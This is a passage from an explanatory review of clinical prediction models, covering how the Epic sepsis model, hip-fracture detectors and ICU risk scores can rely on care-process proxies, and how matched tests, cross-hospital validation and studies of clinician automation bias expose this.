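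The length of each patient's record also matters, because a longer stay produces more scores and so more chances of a high one. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of the patients without sepsis stayed at least 86 hours. The published percentages imply that the model flagged about a fifth of the patients without sepsis in all three analyses, which suggests that the researchers shortened only the septic patients' records.

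An extreme case shows how this could push the AUC below 0.5. An alert that goes off at random in 1% of hours would flag 5% of patients observed for 5 hours and 58% of those observed for 86 hours, giving an AUC of 0.24. Real scores vary much less from hour to hour, so the effect on the Epic model must have been smaller. The catheter studies had the same fault, since researchers counted exposure over unequal periods. Comparing patients who have been in hospital for the same number of hours would avoid it.

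Kamran and colleagues checked whether sparse records explained the result. The median patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment planning, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. They divided the patients into five groups by number of orders, and the model did worse before treatment planning in every group, though the gap was smaller where there were more orders. A lack of data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall. However, they compared every group with all the patients without sepsis, so the difference in observation time remained.

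### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the updated model at four American health systems. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. When they also excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

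The two tests look alike, but they differ in more than the model.

| | First version (Kamran and colleagues) | Second version (Wong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 77,582 hospitalisations at one centre | 227,091 emergency visits and hospitalisations in four systems |
| Median stay without sepsis | 86 hours | About 5 to 24 hours, depending on the system |
| Definition of sepsis | American surveillance or quality-measure criteria | Sepsis-3 |
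| Signs of recognition | Antibiotics, fluids, lactate, blood culture | Antibiotics, lactate, culture of any body fluid |
| AUC before the criteria | 0.62 | 0.82–0.92 |
| AUC before recognition | 0.47 | 0.80–0.90 |

Many people who visit an emergency department go home within hours. They are easy to tell apart from septic patients, and their short visits leave little time for a false alarm, so including them raises any model's AUC. Among emergency department patients, even the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, compared with 0.62 in the earlier study. Improvements in the model therefore cannot explain the whole difference between 0.47 and 0.80.

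Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, which is the fairest comparison. The second version was better at every site, both before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria and before the first sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis. Part of its advantage may come from the adjustment to local data. Still, its small drop in performance at the first order is good evidence that it can detect many cases before staff order the usual tests.

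The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model flagged a septic patient whom nobody treated, the flag counted as a false alarm. A study based on these records therefore cannot show whether the model finds cases that doctors miss altogether.

The model was also in use during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that defined a case. The alert would then appear correct and early. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

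The new model also has practical limits. With thresholds set to catch 60% of septic patients, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. In Michigan, the study excluded 30% of septic patients because they met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using scores from that period.

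The AUC also depends on whether the analysis counts patients or scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies evaluate these models only at the patient level. When Wong and colleagues treated each score as a separate forecast for the rest of the stay, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.83. This score-level AUC is closer to what a nurse needs to know when looking at a single score.

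### Orders as predictors beyond sepsis

Clinicians' actions can predict other outcomes too. The billing models of Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, which used no test results or vital signs, predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions nearly as well as models based on full records did.

| Outcome | AUC with first-day billing data | AUC with full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
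| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose these figures as a benchmark. A model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should do better than one that uses only data on what the staff did. This is a useful minimum, but beating it would not prove that a model works before the staff become concerned, because a model could combine test results with orders and still depend on the orders.

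They also describe how such a model could confuse a doctor. A doctor orders a test because they fear a serious condition, and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model still gives a high risk because of the order. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, the new orders may raise the risk again.

In a study of Boston laboratory tests by Agniel and colleagues, the timing of a test often predicted survival better than its result. The time since the previous test was the best single predictor for 76 of 210 types of test, compared with 56 for the result. Three-year survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal white blood cell count taken less than a day after an earlier count, but 97.4% among those with an abnormally low count taken at least a year after the last one. Doctors rarely order a repeat count within a day unless they think the patient is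 ill.

However, an order does not always indicate concern. Ordering a test was associated with survival for 233 types of test, and for 22 of these it was associated with a *higher* chance of survival. The 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups. What an order indicates therefore depends on local habits.

Test results still add information that orders alone don't provide. For 127 of the 210 types of test, the best model used both the result and the timing. A sepsis model can likewise use real information about the patient's body and still perform worse when clinicians haven't ordered anything.

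### Choosing a sign of recognition

No record shows the moment a doctor first suspects sepsis. Yang and colleagues therefore use recognition proxies, recorded events that stand in for that moment, and describe four kinds.

| Recognition proxy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A note that mentions possible sepsis | Staff may write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | A blood culture or lactate order | It may be part of routine screening |
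| Treatment | Antibiotics or a move to intensive care | The doctor has already made a decision |
| Documentation | A diagnosis code | It may come days later |

Yang and colleagues advise researchers to choose the proxy before the analysis and to test the model only on patients and moments that precede it. Researchers should also say how they handled routine orders and patients who had no recorded sign, then repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies. The choice of proxy can change the result. Kamran and colleagues found that the first Epic model had an AUC of 0.49 before the first diagnostic order and 0.55 before the first treatment order.

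A good result shows only that the model worked before the chosen event. A nurse may have worried for an hour before the doctor ordered a culture, and may have taken the patient's temperature more often during that hour. Removing orders from the model would not remove the effect of the nurse's worry on the data.

A long warning time can be misleading for a similar reason. Yang and colleagues split it into two parts:

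time from alert to sepsis criteria = time from alert to recognition + time from recognition to sepsis criteria

If a doctor orders a culture at 10:00, the alert appears at 11:00 and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 14:00, the alert is three hours early by the usual measure, but it came an hour after the doctor acted. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can have a perfect AUC and an arbitrarily long warning time even if every alert comes after clinicians have recognized the sepsis.

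If a developer claims that a model *recognises* a change in the patient's condition before the staff do, showing that it predicts a later event is not enough, because the patient may still have been well when the alert appeared. Someone also has to establish independently when the change became recognisable.

In the paper's example, reviewers assess a patient on the third day after pancreatic surgery. They see only the observations, drain output and test results available by 6 am, and judge whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery without knowing what happened later or what the model predicted. They repeat this for successive times to find the last "no" and the first "yes". An alert counts as early recognition if it comes between the first "yes" and the first recognition proxy, and as a forecast if it comes before the last "no".

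This would be a much more convincing test than an AUC for recorded sepsis, but it takes experts many hours. Yang and colleagues did not apply it to patient data, so it is not yet clear how often reviewers would agree. They recommend running the model silently during the test so that alerts cannot change what the staff do.

### Planning beds and warning doctors

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that models based on clinicians' actions could be very useful for staffing, logistics and resource allocation. A manager estimating how many patients will need intensive care tonight cannot ask every doctor in the hospital, but a model can collect the doctors' concerns from the orders they have already entered. The forecast is useful to the manager even though each doctor already knew about their own patient, provided it is accurate and the hospital's ordering habits stay much the same.

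They also suggest looking for disagreement between two models. One could estimate risk from the doctor's actions after a scan, and the other from the scan itself. If the first risk is low and the second is high, the case is worth another look, because either the doctor has missed something or the second model has misread the scan.

The case is weaker when a hospital uses the score to choose *which* patient gets a bed. If two patients are equally ill but only one has a doctor who has noticed and ordered cultures, that patient gets the higher score and the bed. The forecast of total beds needed could still be roughly right.

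Early-warning models that rely on clinicians' orders fail when staff most need help. On a crowded ward at night, a doctor may take hours to see a deteriorating patient. Until then there are no orders, and the predicted risk stays low. Yang and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to restrict a model to patients already under investigation if it has been shown to work only in those patients.

Even then, the alert in the invented hospital adds nothing to what the doctor already thought, because it comes entirely from the doctor's culture order. Such an order is eight times as common among patients who develop sepsis as among the others, so it raises the probability of sepsis from 5% to 30%. A doctor who took the alert as independent evidence would count the same suspicion twice and estimate the probability at 77%, which could be enough to start antibiotics that the patient does not need.

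## Hip-fracture images, matched patients and new hospitals

An X-ray's pixels carry traces of how the hospital took the picture, and developers can't remove these by deleting a column, as they can with culture orders in a sepsis model. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much of a fracture detector's accuracy came from such traces. They tested the same model on different sets of patients.

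### A fracture detector that could identify the scanner

The study used 23,557 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, and about 3% of them showed a fracture. A neural network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into a list of numbers. Simple models then used these numbers to predict fracture, five personal variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 care-process variables. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for identifying the scanner model, 0.79 for predicting whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for predicting fracture.

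The care-process variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve on that. Triage is the likely reason, because someone who has just fallen gets an urgent X-ray in the emergency department, while someone with years of hip pain gets one at a clinic, often on a different machine.

To test whether the image model relied on these differences, Badgeley and colleagues kept the same 207 test X-rays with a fracture but compared them with different fracture-free X-rays. The false-alarm figures in the table come from the study's 2018 preprint.

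| Fracture-free X-rays in the comparison | AUC | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,763 in the test data | 0.78 | 26% |
| Random selection, about one per fracture | 0.77 | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 34% |
| Matched on all five personal variables | 0.67 | 45% |
| Matched on personal and care-process variables | 0.52 | 63% |

The model detected about three quarters of the fractures in every row of the table. But it also flagged most of the patients without fractures when their symptoms and care were similar to those of the fracture patients, and its AUC was then no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this problem.

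The model's design made this outcome likely. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and kept only the ten combinations of image features that varied most between X-rays. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A thin fracture line may have had little effect on any of them. The training data also contained only 572 fractures.

A detector by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide passed the same kind of test, with an AUC of 0.99 before and after matching. It first located the hip joint and then examined it at a much higher resolution, and it was trained on more data with more carefully checked fracture labels. The test was easier because the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on, but the result shows that a fracture detector does not have to depend on the scanner.

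### Building a matched test for a rule

The same test works for a points score or an if-then rule. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients later need intensive care. Doctors ordered an urgent blood test for 80 of these 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Low blood pressure was present in 60% of the 100 and 30% of the 900, whether or not doctors had ordered the test. One rule gives a point for the order and a point for low blood pressure, and a second rule uses only the order. Both have an AUC of 0.85.

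The analyst pairs each of the 100 patients with one of the 900 who has the same order status. In 80 pairs both patients have an order, and in 20 neither does. The first rule's AUC falls to 0.63 and the second rule's to 0.50. The ordinary test could not distinguish the first rule, which uses some physiology, from the second, which uses none.

Exact matches become rare when patients are matched on several variables, so the analyst needs a measure of how different two patients are. Badgeley and colleagues used Gower's method, which scores the difference on each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores to give a dissimilarity. For a number such as age, the score is the difference between the two patients divided by the range in the data. For a category such as the ward, it is 0 if the two patients are in the same ward and 1 if they are not. The analyst takes each patient with the outcome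 in turn and picks the most similar patient without it who has not already been used.

The rule must stay fixed throughout, and the matching variables must be known at the time of prediction. A random comparison group of the same size shows whether the smaller sample alone changed the AUC. The analyst should also check that the matched variables no longer predict the outcome, a check similar in purpose to the negative controls in the knee study. Half of the matched patients have the outcome, so the share of alerts that are correct in this group does not estimate the share on a ward.

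Matching on too much can make a sound rule look useless. If doctors give intravenous fluids to every patient with low blood pressure and to nobody else, pairing patients on fluids also pairs them on blood pressure. The first rule's AUC would then fall to 0.50, even though blood pressure helps predict the outcome. Matching on a variable that both the outcome and a predictor affect can also create a false link between the two, which is called collider bias. A causal diagram helps identify such variables in advance.

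Matching on more variables also makes suitable partners harder to find. The invented ward has 90 for the 80 patients with an order, and they would soon run out if the analyst also matched on department and hour. The analyst would then have to accept poor matches, which leave some confounding in place, or drop patients, which limits the result to those who have a counterpart. In the hip study, the number of scanners in the test fell from ten to six as the matching became stricter. Having fewer pairs also makes the estimate less precise. With only 30 pairs, an AUC of 0.65 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.79.

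### Automated searches for shortcuts

A matched test requires people to choose which variables to check, and they tend to choose the ones they already worry about. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search called G-AUDIT, which examines a dataset before anyone relies on a model trained on it. For each recorded attribute, G-AUDIT calculates *utility*, which is how strongly the attribute is associated with the outcome, and *detectability*, which is how well an algorithm can infer the attribute from the model's inputs. An attribute with high values for both is a possible shortcut.

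In 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, for example, the original height of the image was more useful for predicting cancer than the patient's age (utility 0.050 against 0.035). Height was also far more detectable (0.89 against 0.11), even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. It probably stands in for the camera or the clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had a utility of zero, so using it would not improve a model's predictions.

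The team also audited 34,386 intensive care records, using 40 variables from the first 24 hours to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. The use of a ventilator or of drugs that raise blood pressure was also highly detectable. To estimate the possible damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial attribute whose link to the outcome they could control. A fully detectable shortcut with the same utility as some of the real attributes could lower the AUC by as much as 0.2 in the worst case.

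That figure is a warning of a possible loss, since nobody measured one at another hospital. Detecting an attribute also means less in a table than in an image, because the model often receives the attribute directly as a column. The audit cannot show whether a variable is a harmful shortcut. For example, the use of a drug that supports blood pressure is a care-process variable, but it is also good evidence that a patient is in shock. Drenkow and colleagues therefore treat the results as hypotheses for further tests.

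### When a variable changes meaning at another hospital

The most direct way to test a suspect variable is to try the rule where care is different. Even the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, failed on outside data, according to Lasko and colleagues. They also describe a more recent pattern. Adding a second hospital's records to the training data restores accuracy at that hospital, but accuracy at a third can be close to chance.

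Lasko and colleagues trace many of these failures to the way hospitals observe patients. A disease may have the same causes and effects everywhere, but the record contains only what staff chose to measure, when they chose to measure it, with the equipment they had. For example, the Leiden readmission rule counts potassium tests, with a threshold of six in 24 hours. In a unit that routinely measures potassium every four hours, almost everyone would reach that threshold, and the rule would flag nearly all patients except those from heart or chest surgery.

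Pike (2026) measured this effect in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. Pike trained models on 7,762 patients at one Boston hospital to predict death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care, then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals.

| Information in the model | AUC, same hospital | AUC, other hospitals |
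|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest measurements | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Also their severity, trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Also the timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patient's condition improved the predictions everywhere, but the pattern of measurement helped only in Boston. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, adding this pattern made predictions elsewhere slightly worse.

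But when Pike trained the models on patients from many hospitals, the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions in Boston and at hospitals left out of the training. This held even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients. Adding more Boston patients to the original training set brought no clear benefit elsewhere. The variety of practices in the data therefore seems to matter more than the number of patients, and a care-process variable can transfer to new hospitals if the model has learned from hospitals that use it differently.

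A variable can predict an outcome at a new hospital without causing it. Doctors everywhere prescribe insulin for diabetes, so in Carriero and colleagues' artificial example, insulin would predict kidney disease at any hospital where doctors do the same. The pneumonia data came from 78 hospitals, and asthma still looked protective. Testing at a second hospital can expose a proxy only if the link between the proxy and what it stands for does not hold there.

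Testing a model at a similar hospital can also make its predicted risks look more accurate than they would elsewhere. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six centres in America, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They trained models at one centre, tested them at others, and compared the error in predicted risk with a measure of how much the training and test patients differed. The errors grew with the difference, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

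Part of this correlation is expected, because the measure of difference included the outcome itself, and a model trained where recurrence is common will overestimate risk where it is rare. Even so, one good result at a similar centre is weak evidence that a model will work at the next one. For the potassium rule, a single unit with a fixed testing schedule would be a harder and more useful test than several units with Leiden's testing habits.

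### Do causes transfer better?

If proxies fail when practice changes, building rules only from causes seems natural, an approach usually called *causal predictor selection*. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes a strict version by Piccininni, which admits only causes of the outcome, not its consequences. The argument is that smoking, for example, damages the lungs in the same way in every city, even if the number of smokers differs.

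Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks, among them hospital readmission, death in hospital, length of stay in intensive care and sepsis. For each task they used existing research to sort the variables into groups. "Causal" variables almost certainly affect the outcome and are hardly affected by it. "Arguably causal" variables include those with a plausible effect or an effect in both directions. They then trained models on each group and on all the variables, and tested them in the original setting and in a new one.

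In all 16 tasks, models with all the variables had the best accuracy in both settings, within the margin of error. Their accuracy generally fell no more in the new setting than the causal models' accuracy did. In the five tasks with variables that were clearly consequences of the outcome, adding those variables to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new setting.

The causal models may have lost because they had too little information, regardless of whether it was causal. In the task of predicting death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt classed only five of the 7,491 variables as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. The new settings in the diabetes task were racial groups, not hospitals. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, which predicts an advantage for causal models only if the data include all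 direct causes and the change between settings is large. They argue that ordinary datasets rarely meet these conditions, and that advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets on which those methods do better. They suggest the pneumonia problem, predicting deaths outside hospital, as a promising candidate.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) by examining three of the non-medical tasks more closely. Many variables labelled causal had the least stable links to the outcome, while the links for many labelled non-causal hardly changed. They conclude that some labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders, so the experiments did not test the theory under its own assumptions.

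Their simulation shows when each side would be right. In a simplified form, the outcome is

y = x + s × r + noise

where x is the causal variable, r is the other variable, and s is the strength of the link between r and the outcome. During training, s is 1. If x, r and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the average squared errors in the new setting are

- 1 + (1 − s)² for a model that uses both variables
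- 1 + s² for a model that uses only x

If nothing changes (s = 1), the fuller model's error is 1 and the causal model's is 2. If the link reverses (s = −1), the fuller model's error rises to 5 and the causal model's stays at 2. The errors are equal at s = ½, so r is worth including as long as its link keeps more than half of its strength. Machlanski and colleagues tested only the two extremes. The equation doesn't make x a cause or r a proxy, so the simulation shows the value of stable predictors, whether or not they are causes.

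The risk associated with a true cause can also vary between populations. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) analyses diseases that arise only when several causes occur together. Suppose an infection damages the liver in all infected people who drink heavily and in no one else. If half of the infected people drink heavily in one city and a tenth in another, the infection carries a risk of 50% in the first and 10% in the second, although its biology is identical. The paper questions whether the other causes of heart disease, such as the environment and access to preventive care, could be the same everywhere for a score like QRISK3, and whether risk models should be advertised as transportable.

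Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) view proxies more favourably in *When Shift Happens*. They attribute the results of Nastl and Hardt to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between settings, and prove that a model then needs more than the relationships that hold in every setting. Variables that carry information about the confounders can help. For example, severity of illness might be a hidden confounder and the number of test orders its proxy, provided that doctors in both hospitals respond to severity in much the same way.

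Figures from the 2026 conference presentation *When Shifts Happen* suggest that accuracy falls mainly when the selection is limited to the strictly causal variables. With boosted decision trees, accuracy in new settings was 69.9% for the causal variables, 76.7% for the arguably causal ones and 77.0% for all of them. With a neural network, it was 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Leaving out only the clearly non-causal variables therefore changed accuracy very little.

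Pike's results also fit neither slogan. Trends in blood pressure or creatinine are largely consequences of illness, and they transferred well. An older study, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), found that training methods designed for new settings significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the misleading correlation was extreme.

### Choosing predictors by the expected change

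Butler and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the reply to Nastl and Hardt, proposed in March 2026 that developers choose a remedy case by case. Developers first state where they intend to use the model and what is likely to differ there. They then draw a causal diagram with an extra node for each expected change and arrows from that node to the variables it affects. Next, they check whether the stable variables predict well enough and what data and equipment the hospital has. They choose a remedy only after these steps, and it may be to drop a variable, correct it, or update the model at the new site.

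In one example, a model predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood biomarker and a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there signals that severe dementia is near. A model trained at such a clinic would overestimate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the first signs. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the clinic's policy to the prescription, which shows that the prescription is an unstable predictor before anyone has data from the second clinic.

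The reasoning does not always rule out using the consequences of a disease as predictors. If a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, they remain useful once the developers adjust for the new frequency. But if a screening programme finds lung cancer earlier, patients will have lost less weight by diagnosis, and a model that relies on weight loss will need revision.

This position is more plausible than a rule that only causes may enter a model, and it suits care-process variables because clinicians can often name those variables' weak points. But it requires someone to foresee the change. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, that some changes in staffing, policy and professional habits are hard to describe this way, and that an unstable variable can still be useful when the change is small.

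They support the proposal with case studies, whereas Nastl and Hardt used 16 datasets. In a fair comparison, developers would write down which links they expect not to hold in the new hospitals before seeing any data from them. One model would omit the variables in those links, a second would use all the variables, and a third would also use them all but be trained on data from hospitals with varied practices. Pike's results suggest that the third would be hard to beat.

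## Whether clinicians notice a misleading model

Testing a rule at other hospitals takes data that many developers don't have. An easier safeguard is to show clinicians how the model works and rely on them to object to risk factors that make no sense. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Developers often hope that clinicians will catch such errors. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features and machine*, which describes a model for detecting thickened heart muscle, states that a ranking of the model's variables lets clinicians verify that its logic fits medical knowledge.

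Clinicians can notice a misleading model only if they read its explanation correctly and a false risk factor looks false to them. Neither is certain with care-process variables.

### What a SHAP value reports

Many explanations consist of SHAP values, like those in the Bangkok study of surgical infections. For each patient, they satisfy

prediction = average prediction + contribution of variable 1 + contribution of variable 2 + …

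The method calculates the contributions by starting from the average prediction, filling in the patient's values one at a time and recording how the prediction changes. The changes depend on the order in which the values are filled in, so the method averages them over all possible orders.

Suppose a model in the invented surgical example with 1,000 patients predicts complications from the actual length of stay and the complexity of the operation. Its average prediction is 10%. For a patient with a complex operation and a long stay, it predicts 46.2%, and the SHAP values divide the difference of 36.2 percentage points between the two variables.

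| Order of filling in the values | Complex operation adds | Long stay adds |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity first | 8.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Stay first | 0.4 points | 35.8 points |
| Average (SHAP value) | 4.4 points | 31.8 points |

In this example, complexity causes complications and length of stay does not, yet the value for length of stay is seven times as large. The calculation is correct, because the model does rely mainly on length of stay. Changing the entry to a short stay would lower the prediction to 12.5% but would not change the patient's risk.

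Some researchers nevertheless use such rankings to find things to change. *Finding the best trade-off between performance and interpretability in predicting hospital length* says that predicting long stays is important, but that finding the factors staff must attend to in order to prevent them is even more so. It then ranks variables by their importance to the model. The advice to shorten bowel cancer operations also came from a ranking.

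Clinicians may also judge an explanation by whether it agrees with their experience. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart because its top variable matched their first guess. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Agreement with experience is a poor way to detect a proxy. Surgeons know that patients with long stays have had more complications, so a large positive SHAP value for length of stay will look right to them.

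### Reading a regression table as a list of causes

Readers can easily make the same mistake with a transparent formula. A regression table gives each variable's association with the outcome, holding the other variables constant. An analyst can choose those other variables to remove confounding from the estimate of one variable's effect, but the same set rarely removes it for every variable in the table.

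Suppose that 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have high blood pressure. Kidney disease develops in 10% of people with high blood pressure and 2% of the rest, whether or not they smoke. The disease therefore affects 5.2% of smokers and 3.6% of non-smokers. If smoking raises blood pressure and the two groups are otherwise alike, smoking causes the whole difference.

A regression with both variables would give an odds ratio of 5.4 for high blood pressure and exactly 1 for smoking. The ratio of 1 means only that smoking does no damage to the kidneys except through blood pressure, but someone who read both numbers as total effects would conclude that smoking is harmless to the kidneys.

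Carriero and colleagues note that epidemiologists call this misreading the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table in which medical papers often report such results. The researchers in the New Zealand knee study avoided it by interpreting the ratios for complexity and operating time differently, although both came from the same regression.

### Two physicians and a developer read 85 curves

Reading a model can still expose faults, as it did with the asthma term. Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) documented such a review in detail in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission*. They used 15,589 intensive care stays in Münster to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive or intermediate care within three days of discharge to a ward. Their additive model, the same type as Caruana's, had 80 curves for single variables and five terms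 for pairs of variables.

Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 terms in four hours. They had agreed beforehand on four possible faults: a term could reproduce unfair differences in care, reflect an artefact of data collection, contradict medical knowledge or have no clear meaning. They found at least one fault in 33 terms and removed 18, including all five pairs.

The team's best finding concerned a blood-clotting test. The histograms next to the curves showed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so what the model had learned from older results no longer applied. The team removed five curves because of this problem, which nobody had raised before.

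The AUC was 0.646 for the model the team inspected and 0.680 after the review. However, a version with only the 80 single curves had already reached 0.681 before anyone looked at them. Dropping the five pairs, which a program could have done, could therefore account for the whole gain.

Hegselmann and colleagues also report that the reviewers tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence, and were more inclined to trust that the algorithm had found something useful when a curve was hard to interpret. Most curves had some questionable feature, and the researchers expect that different reviewers would often disagree about which to remove.

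None of the four faults was that a variable reflected the care given. The final model kept the number of days in hospital before intensive care, and its most important term was the time since the patient last had a breathing tube. Staff know both when a patient leaves intensive care, so they may be good predictors. But a reviewer looking for contradictions with medical knowledge has little reason to question them. The study also had no list of planted faults, so the number the team missed is unknown.

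### Deliberately biased advice on chest X-rays

Clinicians on a ward see one prediction for one patient and will not have four hours to examine the model. They may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians against a misleading model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

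Participants assessed two patients without AI. For six others, they also saw an AI prediction, which came from an ordinary model in three cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also got a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Another predicted heart failure for overweight patients, and its heatmap highlighted body fat, explained Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers (Axios, *AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

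| Advice | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could have restored almost two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased models or slightly increased the loss. In either case, clinicians were still less accurate than they had been without any AI, even though the heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant areas.

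Clinicians could notice a misleading rule that uses length of stay more easily than an image model that infers age from bone density, because the rule is written out. A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence but not what it inferred, so a bright patch over a collarbone does not show that the model has estimated the patient's age. A written rule such as "80 or over: pneumonia" would be much clearer. But the length-of-stay rule could also be harder to question, because many clinicians could give a reason why a long stay leads to complications, whereas few would defend bone density as a sign of pneumonia.

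### False labels and contrary evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would correct a misleading model when they could see how their patients fared. It reports two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Labels attributed to an AI marked half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

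The labels were false because recovery rates were identical in the two groups. The drug worked moderately well in the first experiment and had no effect in the second.

| | First experiment, "high" | First experiment, "low" | Second experiment, "high" | Second experiment, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
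| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Mean rating of the drug (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and ended up believing them. Their own choices limited the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show reliably that patients recovered just as often without the drug. But lack of evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the average physician treated 11 of the "low" patients and left 19 untreated, which allows a fairer comparison, and still rated a useless drug at 47.

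The ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Some physicians may have rated how often patients recovered after taking the drug instead of how much the drug changed their chances. If so, they confused a forecast with an effect, as people do when they mistake a proxy for a cause. This would not explain why the ratings differed between the labels.

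Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians online, relied on them to report their own profession, and gave them no medical history for any patient. The physicians were also not told whether anyone had validated the AI. With so little other information, it was reasonable for them to trust the labels at first. They saw no explanations, so the experiments show automation bias but do not test whether an explanation would reduce it.

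### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of AI explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first part of the study, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph once with AI advice and once without. For each participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

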